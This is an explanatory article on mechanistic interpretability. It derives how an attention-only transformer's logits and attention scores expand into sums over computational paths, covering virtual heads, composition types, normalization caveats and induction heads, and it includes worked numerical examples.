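# Writing a transformer's output as a sum over computational paths

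## The parts of a transformer and what counts as a path

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every token that could come next. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum. Writing the model as a product of layers and multiplying it out, as one would (1 + a)(1 + b), therefore gives a sum with one term for each path from an input token to an output score. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) turned this into a method they called path expansion, for reverse-engineering small language models. They credit Dong and colleagues with deriving the same structure earlier, in work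 on what attention networks can express.

### From a token to the scores for the next one

Our example traces the last word of the text "The quick brown fox" through GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a vector of 768 numbers at each token position, and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each (Taylor, 2024, *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*). It is a decoder-only transformer, so it computes the vector at each position using only that position and earlier ones. The four words become the token numbers 464, 2068, 7586 and 21831, the last of which is "fox".

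GPT-2 first looks up the column for "fox" in the embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one column of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It then adds a second vector that depends only on the position, so "fox" in fourth place starts out different from "fox" in tenth place. The sum of the two vectors is the starting vector, $x_0$. The other three positions get their starting vectors in the same way.

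Twelve layers follow, each with an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part. Only attention moves information between positions. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers. Researchers call the 3,072 intermediate values neurons.

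Before each attention or MLP part, a normalization step rescales the vector. The usual version subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned weights. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note that newer models such as Llama 2 drop the subtraction and keep the rescaling. The input-dependent division and the MLP's nonlinear functions both get in the way of multiplying the output out into a sum over paths. Elhage and colleagues ignore normalization in their main equations and study "attention-only" models, which have no MLPs.

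After the last layer and a final normalization, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, with one row per vocabulary token, turns the vector at the "fox" position into 50,257 scores. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_m e^{\ell_m}}$$

where $\ell_k$ is the logit of token $k$. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by $e$, about 2.72. Adding 1 to every logit changes nothing.

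The loss at one position is $-\ln p$, measured in nats, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Averaging this loss over many positions measures how good the predictions are. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats at that position, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of 10.82 nats. If the average loss rises by 0.1 nats, the geometric mean of the right token's probability falls by a little under 10 percent.

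### The residual stream

Elhage and colleagues call the vector at a token position, as it travels up through the layers, the residual stream. Every layer applies a matrix to the stream to get its input, and adds its result back into the stream; papers in the field speak of "reading" and "writing". If $a_\ell$ is the output of the attention part of layer $\ell$ at some position and $m_\ell$ the output of the MLP, then

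$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell).$$

The final vector is the embedding plus everything that any layer has added on the way.

Classical feed-forward networks work differently, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out: there, each layer replaces the state that it received. The third layer of such a network gets $f_2(f_1(x))$, and whatever the second layer failed to pass on from the first is lost. The third layer of a transformer gets $x_0 + o_1 + o_2$, where $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the outputs of the first two. Suppose that it begins by multiplying with a matrix $M$. Then it obtains

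$$M(x_0 + o_1 + o_2) = Mx_0 + Mo_1 + Mo_2,$$

and each earlier output has its own share in the result.

The layer receives the three parts as a single vector, but training can shape $M$ so that it gives nearly zero for the directions that $o_2$ occupies and lets $o_1$ through. This is possible because a single GPT-2 head can write into only 64 of the 768 dimensions. The output of any component can thus feed directly into any later one, however many layers lie between them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) represents the model as a graph, with an edge from one component to another whenever the first's output can contribute to the second's input.

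A layer's output stays in the sum, and a later layer can cancel it only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, apparently to free up space. The sum then contains both terms, which may each be large even though their total is close to zero.

Ignoring constant bias terms, the final stream at one position in GPT-2 is the sum of 157 vectors: the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Since the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum of 157 numbers, once the scale of the final normalization is known. Ferrando and colleagues use this sum to measure how much each component contributes directly to a prediction. The sum is over components rather than paths, because each component's number can combine the effects of many paths. For example, a head in layer 9 computes its output from a stream to which eight layers have already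 added, so its number includes the effects of everything that reached it.

Some transformers now use "hyper-connections" instead of a single running sum. These carry several parallel streams and mix them with learned matrices. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) credits them with more stable training and better benchmark results. According to *GHC* (2026), several recent large language models have adopted a simplified variant with no mixing between the streams. Each stream in that variant is again a running sum, so the additive description still applies, but each stream has to be tracked separately.

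### One attention head in two parts

An attention head copies information from some positions to others and transforms it on the way. Elhage and colleagues observed that the choice of positions is separate from the transformation, and that the usual way of writing attention makes this hard to see.

The usual way has three steps. At each position $j$, a matrix $W_V$ compresses the stream vector $x_j$ from 768 numbers to 64, giving the value vector. For each destination position $i$, the head takes a weighted average of the value vectors at positions up to and including $i$, with weights $A_{ij}$. A matrix $W_O$ then expands the average back to 768 numbers, and the head adds these to the stream at position $i$. Written as one formula, the head's output is

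$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

The table of weights $A$ is the attention pattern. It has one row per destination, and the weights in each row are positive and add up to 1. The attention pattern determines where information moves, while the OV matrix $W_{OV}$ determines which aspects of $x_j$ the head picks up and in what form they arrive. Elhage and colleagues write the head as $A \otimes W_{OV}$, where $\otimes$ means that $A$ acts across positions and $W_{OV}$ acts on the vector at each position.

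The weights come from the stream too. For a destination $i$ and a source $j$ the head computes an attention score, and a softmax turns the scores in each row into weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Here $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK matrix, where $W_Q$ produces the head's query vector at the destination and $W_K$ produces its key vector at the source. The 64 is the head size.

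A small example shows that an attention head's nonlinearity comes from its attention weights. Let the residual stream have width 2 and the text two tokens, with $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$. Let the OV matrix double every vector, and let the second position have a score of $\ln 4$ for the first token and 0 for itself. The softmax gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the head adds $0.8\,(2,0) + 0.2\,(0,2) = (1.6,\ 0.4)$ at the second position. If we double $x_1$ and hold the weights fixed, the output becomes $(3.2,\ 0.4)$. The first token's contribution doubles and the second's stays the same, as linearity requires. In the real head, the score for the first token also doubles, to $\ln 16$, and the weights shift to 16/17 and 1/17. The output is then about $(3.76,\ 0.12)$, so the second token's contribution falls by more than two thirds even though $x_2$ did not change.

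So a head is linear in the stream if and only if its attention pattern is fixed. Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice. They record every head's attention pattern in a normal first run, then force each head to use its recorded pattern in the second, whatever the stream contains. With the patterns frozen, an attention-only model computes its logits as a linear function of the input tokens, ignoring normalization. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses the same property to separate contributions in a small model. That model's second attention layer receives three terms and outputs three separate terms, because the weighted sum treats each one independently.

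The frozen attention patterns come from one input, so a different text gives a different linear function. The frozen model also doesn't explain why a head put its weight on one token and not another, since the recorded pattern replaces the computation that produced those weights.

### Paths, their order, and ablation

In an attention-only transformer, a path starts at the embedding of an input token, passes through a sequence of heads, each in a later layer than the one before, and ends at the logits. It skips all other layers by staying in the residual stream. The path term is the part of the logits that the path contributes, and the order of the path is the number of heads it passes through. One path of order two in the example text starts at "quick", goes through a head in layer 2 that moves information to "brown", then through a head in layer 7 that moves it to "fox", and ends at the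 logits. The direct path has order zero because it runs from embedding to unembedding without entering any layer.

Researchers can choose how finely to divide the model. Taylor first counts paths through whole layers, then splits them by head and, if necessary, by token position. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) study networks that have no residual stream and define a path as a list of neurons, exactly one from each layer. The word "path" is also used more loosely. Barez and colleagues define "path patching" as replacing what travels along a single edge, which many complete paths may share.

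Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative, running the rest of the computation, and measuring how much the loss or another metric changes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output, or its output on another input, and the choice affects the result. Setting a head's output to zero also removes any constant amount it adds on every text, which later layers may depend on. Replacing the output with its average keeps that constant amount.

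Ablating a path is harder than ablating a head because a head's output is a vector in memory that one can overwrite, while a path term, as Elhage and colleagues point out, is implicit and appears only when someone expands the equations. Overwriting a head removes every path through it. Unless the attention patterns are frozen, it also changes where later heads attend, which changes the size of paths that never went through the ablated head.

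Researchers accept this difficulty because the hidden state is hard to interpret directly. Its 768 axes have no meaning of their own, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. It is also crowded. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions. A path term avoids the problem because it begins at a token and ends at a logit, and one can multiply the matrices in between without interpreting the intermediate vectors. For the direct path, the product is $W_U W_E$, a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for "Barack" and "Obama" is the amount that "Barack" adds to the logit of "Obama". Liu and colleagues also use paths because two strong paths with opposite signs can cancel,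 and measuring only a neuron's net effect would miss both. However, the table for GPT-2's vocabulary has about 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding what it means to query a large database.

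## Deriving the sum over paths for attention-only transformers

Elhage and colleagues need each layer to be a linear map to multiply the layers out, so they hold the attention patterns fixed and leave out MLPs, normalization and biases.

### A head as one linear map

The residual streams of a text form a table $x$ with one vector per position. The tensor product $A \otimes W$ acts on this table as a single map:

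$$[(A \otimes W)\,x]_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W x_j.$$

To get the new vector at position $i$, we apply $W$ to the vector at every position and then take a weighted sum of the results, with weights from row $i$ of $A$. Taking the weighted sum first and then applying $W$ gives the same vector.

If we stack the vectors of all positions into one long column, the tensor product $A \otimes W$ is also an ordinary matrix made of blocks. The block in row $i$ and column $j$ is $W$ multiplied by the number $A_{ij}$. For "The quick brown fox" in GPT-2, a head's matrix is a 4-by-4 grid of blocks, each 768 by 768. The six blocks above the diagonal are zero because no position attends to a later one.

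Applying one tensor product after another follows a simple rule:

$$(A \otimes W)(B \otimes V) = AB \otimes WV.$$

This follows directly from the definition. At position $i$ the left side is $\sum_j A_{ij} W \sum_k B_{jk} V x_k$, and collecting the numbers in front of each $x_k$ gives $\sum_k (AB)_{ik}\, WV x_k$. So we can multiply the matrices that act on positions separately from the ones that act on vectors.

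With $\text{Id}$ for the identity, which changes nothing, the three steps of a head are $\text{Id} \otimes W_V$, $A \otimes \text{Id}$ and $\text{Id} \otimes W_O$. The rule collapses them into one map:

$$(\text{Id} \otimes W_O)(A \otimes \text{Id})(\text{Id} \otimes W_V) = A \otimes W_O W_V = A \otimes W_{OV}.$$

A layer contains several heads, and the derivation needs their outputs to add. The original description of the transformer hides this. It stacks the averaged value vectors $r^1, r^2, \dots$ of all heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut the large matrix into one block per head, and the product becomes $W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \dots$, a plain sum of head outputs. The residual stream also carries the old vector past the layer unchanged. A whole attention layer is therefore the map

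$$\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h.$$

### One layer

Let $t$ be the text as a table of one-hot vectors. Each position has a list of 50,257 numbers, with a 1 in the place of its token and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by $W_E$ picks out the token's embedding. A one-layer model turns $t$ into logits with the map

$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E).$$

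The factors act from right to left: embedding, attention layer, unembedding. Multiplying out the bracket gives

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big).$$

The first term is the direct path, the only term in a transformer with no layers. It cannot move information between positions, so it predicts the next token from the current one alone. At best, it approximates the logarithm of how often each token follows another. In a model with layers, Elhage and colleagues expect the direct path to supply the part of these statistics that the other terms don't.

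For each earlier position $j$, a head's term multiplies the column of $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ for the token at $j$ by $A_{ij}$ and adds the result to the logits at position $i$. The column lists that token's effect on the logit of every possible next token. The source token at $j$, the later destination token at $i$, and the next token whose logit changes form what Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram.

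The two factors limit what one head can express. The attention weight links source and destination, the column links source and next token, and neither factor links all three. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the weights of trained one-layer models.

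A skip-trigram table doesn't fully describe a head, because the softmax divides each weight by a total over all positions up to the destination, so $A_{ij}$ also depends on the other tokens in the text. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a task where this matters. The input contains two names and then repeats one of them, as in "John Mary Mary", and the model must output the name that occurs only once. A one-layer model with a single head gave each name a probability of about one half, while a one-layer model with two heads got every case right.

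The sum over paths shows how the two-head model picks the right name. At the last position, one head's output points mainly towards the sum of the two names, and the other's points mainly towards the right name minus the wrong one. When the two outputs are added, their contributions to the wrong name roughly cancel. The second head's output can favour the right name because its attention changes with the arrangement of the names, which a fixed table of token triples can't reproduce.

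### Two layers and the general formula

Write $H_1$ for the sum of $A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h$ over the heads of the first layer, and $H_2$ for the same sum over the second. The two layers together are

$$(\text{Id} + H_2)(\text{Id} + H_1) = \text{Id} + H_1 + H_2 + H_2 H_1.$$

There is no $H_1 H_2$ because the first layer never receives the output of the second. With embedding and unembedding added, the model becomes

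$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{h} A^{h} \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h} W_E\big) + \sum_{h_2,\,h_1} \big(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\big) \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\big).$$

The middle sum runs over the heads of both layers. The last sum runs over every pair of a second-layer head $h_2$ and a first-layer head $h_1$, and its terms are the virtual attention heads.

A second-layer head therefore appears in several terms. Its own term is its effect on the embeddings alone, as if the first layer did not exist. Its virtual-head terms are its effects on what the first-layer heads wrote. Its output in the running model is the sum of all these terms.

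Each further layer multiplies everything so far by $\text{Id} + H$. Every existing term then appears once unchanged, for the path that skips the new layer, and once more for each head in that layer. It helps to treat the skip as one more head, numbered 0, with $A^0 = \text{Id}$ and $W_{OV}^0 = \text{Id}$, as Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, do in their earlier decomposition. The formula for $L$ layers is then

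$$T = \sum_{(h_1, \dots, h_L)} \big(A^{h_L} \cdots A^{h_1}\big) \otimes \big(W_U\, W_{OV}^{h_L} \cdots W_{OV}^{h_1}\, W_E\big),$$

where each $h_\ell$ is either 0 or one of the heads in layer $\ell$. The choice of all zeros is the direct path, and the order of a path is the number of choices that are not zero. Elhage and colleagues mention the same device but keep the residual stream separate, since it behaves differently from a head.

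Each term combines a product of attention patterns, which changes with the input, and a product of weight matrices, which is fixed after training. One can therefore compute a path's vocabulary table once and use it for every text. *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (2024) also labels a path by its head in each layer. It gives each path its own "effective weights" and studies how a network learns to combine the paths through these weights.

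Ferrando and colleagues write the same four groups of terms in different notation. Their vectors are rows, so their matrices appear from left to right in the order in which they act, and the virtual-head term is $x W_{OV}^1 W_{OV}^2 W_U$. They also omit the attention patterns to keep the formula short.

### Two heads on two tokens

We can check the formula by hand on a small model with two layers, one head per layer, a residual stream of width 2, and a vocabulary of two tokens. The text contains both tokens, with embeddings $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$. The embedding and unembedding matrices are the identity, so the final residual stream is the pair of logits.

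In head 1, both positions attend entirely to position 1, and the OV matrix swaps the two coordinates and halves them. In head 2, position 2 attends equally to both positions, position 1 can attend only to itself, and the OV matrix doubles every vector:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_{OV}^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_{OV}^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

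In an ordinary forward pass, head 1 takes $(1, 0)$ from position 1, turns it into $(0,\ 0.5)$, and adds that at both positions. The streams become $(1,\ 0.5)$ and $(0,\ 1.5)$. At position 2, head 2 averages the two streams to get $(0.5,\ 1)$ and doubles that to $(1, 2)$. Adding this to the stream at position 2 gives the output $(0,\ 1.5) + (1,\ 2) = (1,\ 3.5)$.

The path expansion starts from the embeddings every time and never uses an intermediate stream. For the virtual head it needs two products:

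$$A^2 A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV}^2 W_{OV}^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Path | Attention from position 2 to positions 1 and 2 | Effect of the matrix | Term at position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 0 and 1 | none | (0, 1) |
| Head 1 | 1 and 0 | swap and halve | (0, 0.5) |
| Head 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | double | (1, 1) |
| Virtual head (head 1, then head 2) | 1 and 0 | swap | (0, 1) |
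| Sum | | | (1, 3.5) |

The four terms add up to the output of the ordinary run. Head 2's output in that run was $(1, 2)$, and the expansion splits it into $(1, 1)$, which comes from the embeddings, and $(0, 1)$, which comes from head 1's output.

We can split the terms further by input token. The first token contributes head 1's term, the virtual head's term, and $(1, 0)$ of head 2's term, for a total of $(1,\ 1.5)$. The second token contributes the direct path's term and the remaining $(0, 1)$ of head 2's term, for a total of $(0, 2)$.

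The softmax turns logits of 1 and 3.5 into a probability of 0.92 for the second vocabulary token. Without the virtual head's term, the logits would be 1 and 2.5, and the probability would be 0.82.

### Virtual attention heads

When attention head $h_2$ moves information that head $h_1$ has already moved, the two together act as a virtual attention head. No part of the model's code corresponds to this virtual head, but its term in the sum has the same form as an ordinary head's, with $A^{h_2} A^{h_1}$ as its attention pattern and $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ as its OV matrix.

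The product of two attention patterns is itself a valid attention pattern. Its entry for destination $i$ and source $k$ is

$$\big(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\big)_{ik} = \sum_j A^{h_2}_{ij} A^{h_1}_{jk},$$

which adds up the routes from $k$ to $i$ over every possible stop $j$. Each row of the product is an average of rows of $A^{h_1}$, so its entries are never negative and add up to 1. Nothing flows backwards from later positions either, because neither head allows it.

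The virtual head's pattern can differ from the patterns of both heads that form it. In the small model, from position 2, head 2 puts half of its attention on position 2 itself, but the virtual head puts all of its attention on position 1. The vector that head 2 picks up at position 2 includes $(0,\ 0.5)$, which head 1 moved there from position 1. The virtual term $(0, 1)$ combines two routes of equal size, one passing through position 1 and the other through position 2.

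If two heads in successive layers both attend to the previous token, their virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already do this. They also imagine combining a head that finds the subject of a clause with one that finds the previous clause, which would give a virtual head that finds the subject of the previous clause.

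The virtual head's OV matrix, $W_O^{h_2} W_V^{h_2} W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1}$, determines whether the virtual head passes on any information. The product of the middle two matrices, $W_V^{h_2} W_O^{h_1}$, is only 64 by 64 in GPT-2, and it gives the overlap between the directions the first head writes to and those the second head reads from. If there is no overlap, this product is zero and the virtual head contributes nothing, however strongly its attention pattern links two positions.

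Elhage and colleagues call this kind of combination V-composition, because the first head's output passes through the value side of the second. The first head can also change where the second head attends, by affecting that head's queries and keys. The frozen pattern $A^{h_2}$ already includes this effect, so the expansion of the logits has no separate term for it.

Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads contributed little in the small two-layer language model they studied, but suspected that larger models might rely on them more. Adhikari found that the virtual head is essential in a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on the same task with names. When Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from only the second head's value input, accuracy dropped by about 93 percent. The queries and keys still received the full stream, so both attention patterns were unchanged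 and the intervention removed exactly the virtual head's term.

The task has only 60 possible inputs. If the model originally got all of them right, a drop of 93 percent leaves four correct, fewer than the ten expected from guessing among the six names, so the remaining terms seem to favour wrong names. The model has a residual stream of width 8 and learned a single task, so this result shows that training can produce a virtual head that the model depends on, but it doesn't show how common such heads are in language models.

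### What fails without each assumption

The derivation excludes MLPs because expanding the product requires each layer's response to a sum to equal the sum of its responses to the individual terms. The nonlinear functions in an MLP break this rule. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. If one path contributes 1 to a neuron's input and another contributes −1, the input is 0 and so is the output. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 1 and 0, which add up to 1. GPT-2 uses a smoother function with the same problem.

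The expansion still holds up to the neurons' inputs, since those are linear in the stream. Elhage and colleagues write the MLP's inputs in a one-layer model as the same kind of sum, with the MLP's input matrix in place of the unembedding. But MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so leaving them out is the largest simplification.

**Frozen attention patterns.** The formula for $T$ is exact on any given text if each $A$ is the attention pattern the model computes for that text. It is no longer exact if someone changes the input or removes a term but keeps the old patterns.

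To measure the error in the small model, suppose head 2's attention score is the second coordinate of the destination vector times the sum of the coordinates of the source vector. On the original text, both positions then get a score of 2.25 from position 2, which produces the equal attention assumed above. If the first token's embedding is doubled to $(2, 0)$, the frozen expansion also doubles that token's total contribution of $(1,\ 1.5)$ and predicts an output of $(2, 5)$. In the real model, the scores at position 2 become 6 and 4, head 2 puts 88 percent of its attention on position 1, and the output is about $(3.5,\ 4.2)$. The second vocabulary token therefore has a probability of 0.67 in the real model, compared with 0.95 in the frozen expansion.

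The derivation ignores normalization or folds it into the weights. Subtracting the mean is a linear map that removes one direction from the vector, and the learned weights multiply each coordinate by a constant, so we can merge both into the next matrix. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ is harder to handle, because $\sigma_j$ depends on the whole stream at position $j$ and hence on every path that has reached it.

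The usual remedy is to hold $\sigma_j$ at the value it took on the input, as with the attention patterns. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that this makes the step linear without changing the computed result. A head's weight $A_{ij}$ then becomes $A_{ij}/\sigma_j$, and every path through that head picks up the factor $1/\sigma_j$. Elhage and colleagues note that paths through different sets of layers pick up different factors, which makes their sizes hard to compare.

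Holding the scale fixed also means that an attention head's term in the sum can differ from the effect of removing the head. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this difference on the smallest GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. For each head, they computed its direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the final scale held fixed. They then subtracted the head's output from the final stream, let the scale adjust, and recorded how far the logit moved. Over 1,000 text sequences, the two numbers differed on average by 49 percent of the typical size of the effect. The contributions still add up to the logit in this model.

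Baroni and colleagues also removed the division. They replaced each standard deviation with a fixed average, one normalization step at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement. In the resulting model the gap was zero. Its loss on held-out web text was 0.07 nats higher than that of a GPT-2 that kept its normalization and received the same amount of extra training. For the largest GPT-2 the difference was 0.03 nats, so this assumption can be made true with a small increase in loss, at least for models of that generation.

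A layer with a bias adds a constant vector to its output, so composing such layers no longer gives a product of linear maps. One can restore linearity by adding a coordinate that always equals 1 to the residual stream and storing the biases as weights on it. The expansion then contains extra paths that begin at a bias instead of a token.

With frozen patterns and no normalization, these paths are easy to handle because each row of an attention pattern sums to 1, so averaging leaves a vector unchanged if it is the same at every position. If head 1 in the small model also added $(0.1,\ 0)$ everywhere, the output would rise by $(0.1,\ 0)$ directly and by $(0.2,\ 0)$ through head 2, whatever the attention patterns were. Dong and colleagues prove that, in general, all biases together add one constant vector that does not depend on the input.

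The embedding needs a similar adjustment for GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so every path has a second version that starts from the position vector. The models of Elhage and colleagues use position only to compute queries and keys, so $W_E$ is the only embedding term in their formula for the logits.

### The expansion as a perturbation series

Taylor derives the same sum with diagrams. In graphical tensor notation, which physicists developed, each array of numbers is a shape with one line for each of its indices, so a vector has one line and a matrix has two. Joining two lines means multiplying the arrays and summing over the shared index, and a bare line is an identity matrix.

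The embedded text $x$ has two lines, one for the position and one for the entries of the vector. With frozen patterns and one head per layer, the four terms of a two-layer model look like this:

```
direct path    position ──────────────── x ───────────────────────────── W_U ─ logits
head 1         position ──────── A1 ──── x ─ W_V1 ─ W_O1 ─────────────── W_U ─ logits
head 2         position ── A2 ────────── x ─────────────── W_V2 ─ W_O2 ─ W_U ─ logits
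virtual head   position ── A2 ── A1 ──── x ─ W_V1 ─ W_O1 ─ W_V2 ─ W_O2 ─ W_U ─ logits
```

In the diagram, everything to the left of $x$ moves information between positions and everything to the right transforms vectors, corresponding to the two sides of $\otimes$. The chain of $A$'s on the left is the virtual head's attention pattern, and the chain of $W$'s on the right is its OV matrix.

To derive these diagrams, Taylor treats the first layer's output as a perturbation, a correction $\delta$ added to the original input $x$, so the second layer receives $x + \delta$. Taylor keeps the two terms separate and follows each through the second layer, much as physicists expand a complicated system around a simpler one they can solve.

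An attention layer uses its input in three places: the queries, the keys and the values. Each place can receive either $x$ or $\delta$, which makes eight combinations. Both $x$ and $\delta$ also pass the second layer unchanged, which brings the total to ten terms. Three involve no composition between layers: $x$, $\delta$, and the second layer acting on $x$ alone. In three more, $\delta$ enters the second layer in exactly one place, and in the last four it enters in two or three. Freezing the second layer's attention pattern removes the choice for queries and keys, which reduces the ten terms to the four in the diagram.

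Taylor acknowledges that the ten-term version is not strictly correct, since the softmax does not act on each part of a sum separately, but regards the attention nonlinearities as fairly close to linear. How close they are depends on how much the attention scores change. In the small model, doubling one embedding raised head 2's attention from 50 to 88 percent, a change that no linear approximation of the softmax would capture well. The four-term version does not have this error on the text that produced its frozen attention patterns.

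A perturbation series is most useful when each correction is smaller than the last, so that one can stop early. The algebra does not guarantee this for a transformer. In the small model, the virtual head's term $(0, 1)$ is twice as large as head 1's term $(0,\ 0.5)$, because head 2 doubles its input.

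## Expanding the attention scores into paths

The logit expansion has no term for how one head changes where a later head attends. Elhage and colleagues recover part of this missing computation by multiplying out the attention scores.

### A score as a sum over pairs of paths

If we leave out the division by $\sqrt{64}$, the score of source $j$ for destination $i$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. This score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of $x_i$ and $x_j$ when we hold the other fixed.

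In the first layer both vectors are embeddings. The score is then one entry of the table $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, which has a row for every possible destination token and a column for every possible source token. In the second layer each vector is already a sum of the embedding and the outputs of the $H$ first-layer heads. Let $u_i^a$ be the vector that head $a$ added at position $i$, with $a = 0$ standing for the embedding itself. Then

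$$s_{ij} = \Big(\sum_{a=0}^{H} u_i^a\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_{b=0}^{H} u_j^b\Big) = \sum_{a=0}^{H}\sum_{b=0}^{H} (u_i^a)^\top W_{QK}\, u_j^b,$$

which has $(1+H)^2$ terms. GPT-2 has 12 heads per layer, so without its MLPs a second-layer score would have 169 terms. One uses the embeddings on both sides. In 12 terms a first-layer head supplies only the query side, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition. In another 12 a first-layer head supplies only the key side (K-composition), and in the remaining 144 there is a first-layer head on each side.

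Each term traces back to tokens. With $t_k$ for the one-hot vector of the token at position $k$,

$$(u_i^a)^\top W_{QK}\, u_j^b = \sum_{k,\,l} A^a_{ik}\, A^b_{jl}\; t_k^\top \big(W_E^\top W_{OV}^{a\,\top} W_{QK} W_{OV}^b W_E\big)\, t_l.$$

Elhage and colleagues write such a term as $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$. The pattern $A_q$ moves information to the destination for use in the query, $A_k$ moves information to the source for use in the key, and $W$ assigns a number to each pair of tokens. A logit term follows one path from a token to the output, while a score term has two paths that start at two tokens and meet in a product. Doubling every embedding with the first-layer patterns frozen would therefore double each logit term and quadruple each score term.

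With one head per layer, the attention score has only four terms, and one can delete them in pairs. Adhikari did this in the two-layer model trained on the task with names, which also depended on its virtual head. Subtracting the first layer's output from the query input alone deletes the two terms with a head on the query side, and this lowered accuracy by about 100 percent. The same subtraction on the key input lowered accuracy by only about 27 percent, so this model relied far more on Q-composition than on K-composition.

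### The induction head as one term

An induction head completes a repeated sequence. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". To produce "Sally" by attention, a head at the second "Aunt" has to attend to the token after the first "Aunt" and raise that token's logit.

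In a first-layer head, the key at "Sally" depends only on "Sally" and its position, so it carries no information about the word before it. A two-layer model gets around this with a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and copies that token's information one position forward. The key at "Sally" then contains "Aunt", which matches the query from the second "Aunt". In the second-layer head's score, the whole mechanism is the term

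$$\text{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W, \qquad W = W_E^\top W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E.$$

The identity on the query side means the query comes from the destination token itself. The previous-token head's pattern $A^{\text{prev}}$ means the key at position $j$ comes from the token at $j-1$. The matrix $W$ compares the two tokens, and in an induction head it gives a high score when they are the same.

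A small example uses a vocabulary of four tokens: a start marker, "Aunt", "Sally" and "!". At each position, the stream has four coordinates for the current token and four more where the first-layer head stores a copy of the previous token. The second-layer head takes its query from the first four coordinates and its key from the last four. The score is 4 when the query and key match and 0 otherwise. The scores and attention weights at the last position of "Aunt Sally! Aunt" are as follows.

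| Position | Token | Token copied there by the first-layer head | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | start marker | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Aunt | start marker | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Sally | Aunt | 4 | 0.93 |
| 4 | ! | Sally | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | Aunt | ! | 0 | 0.02 |

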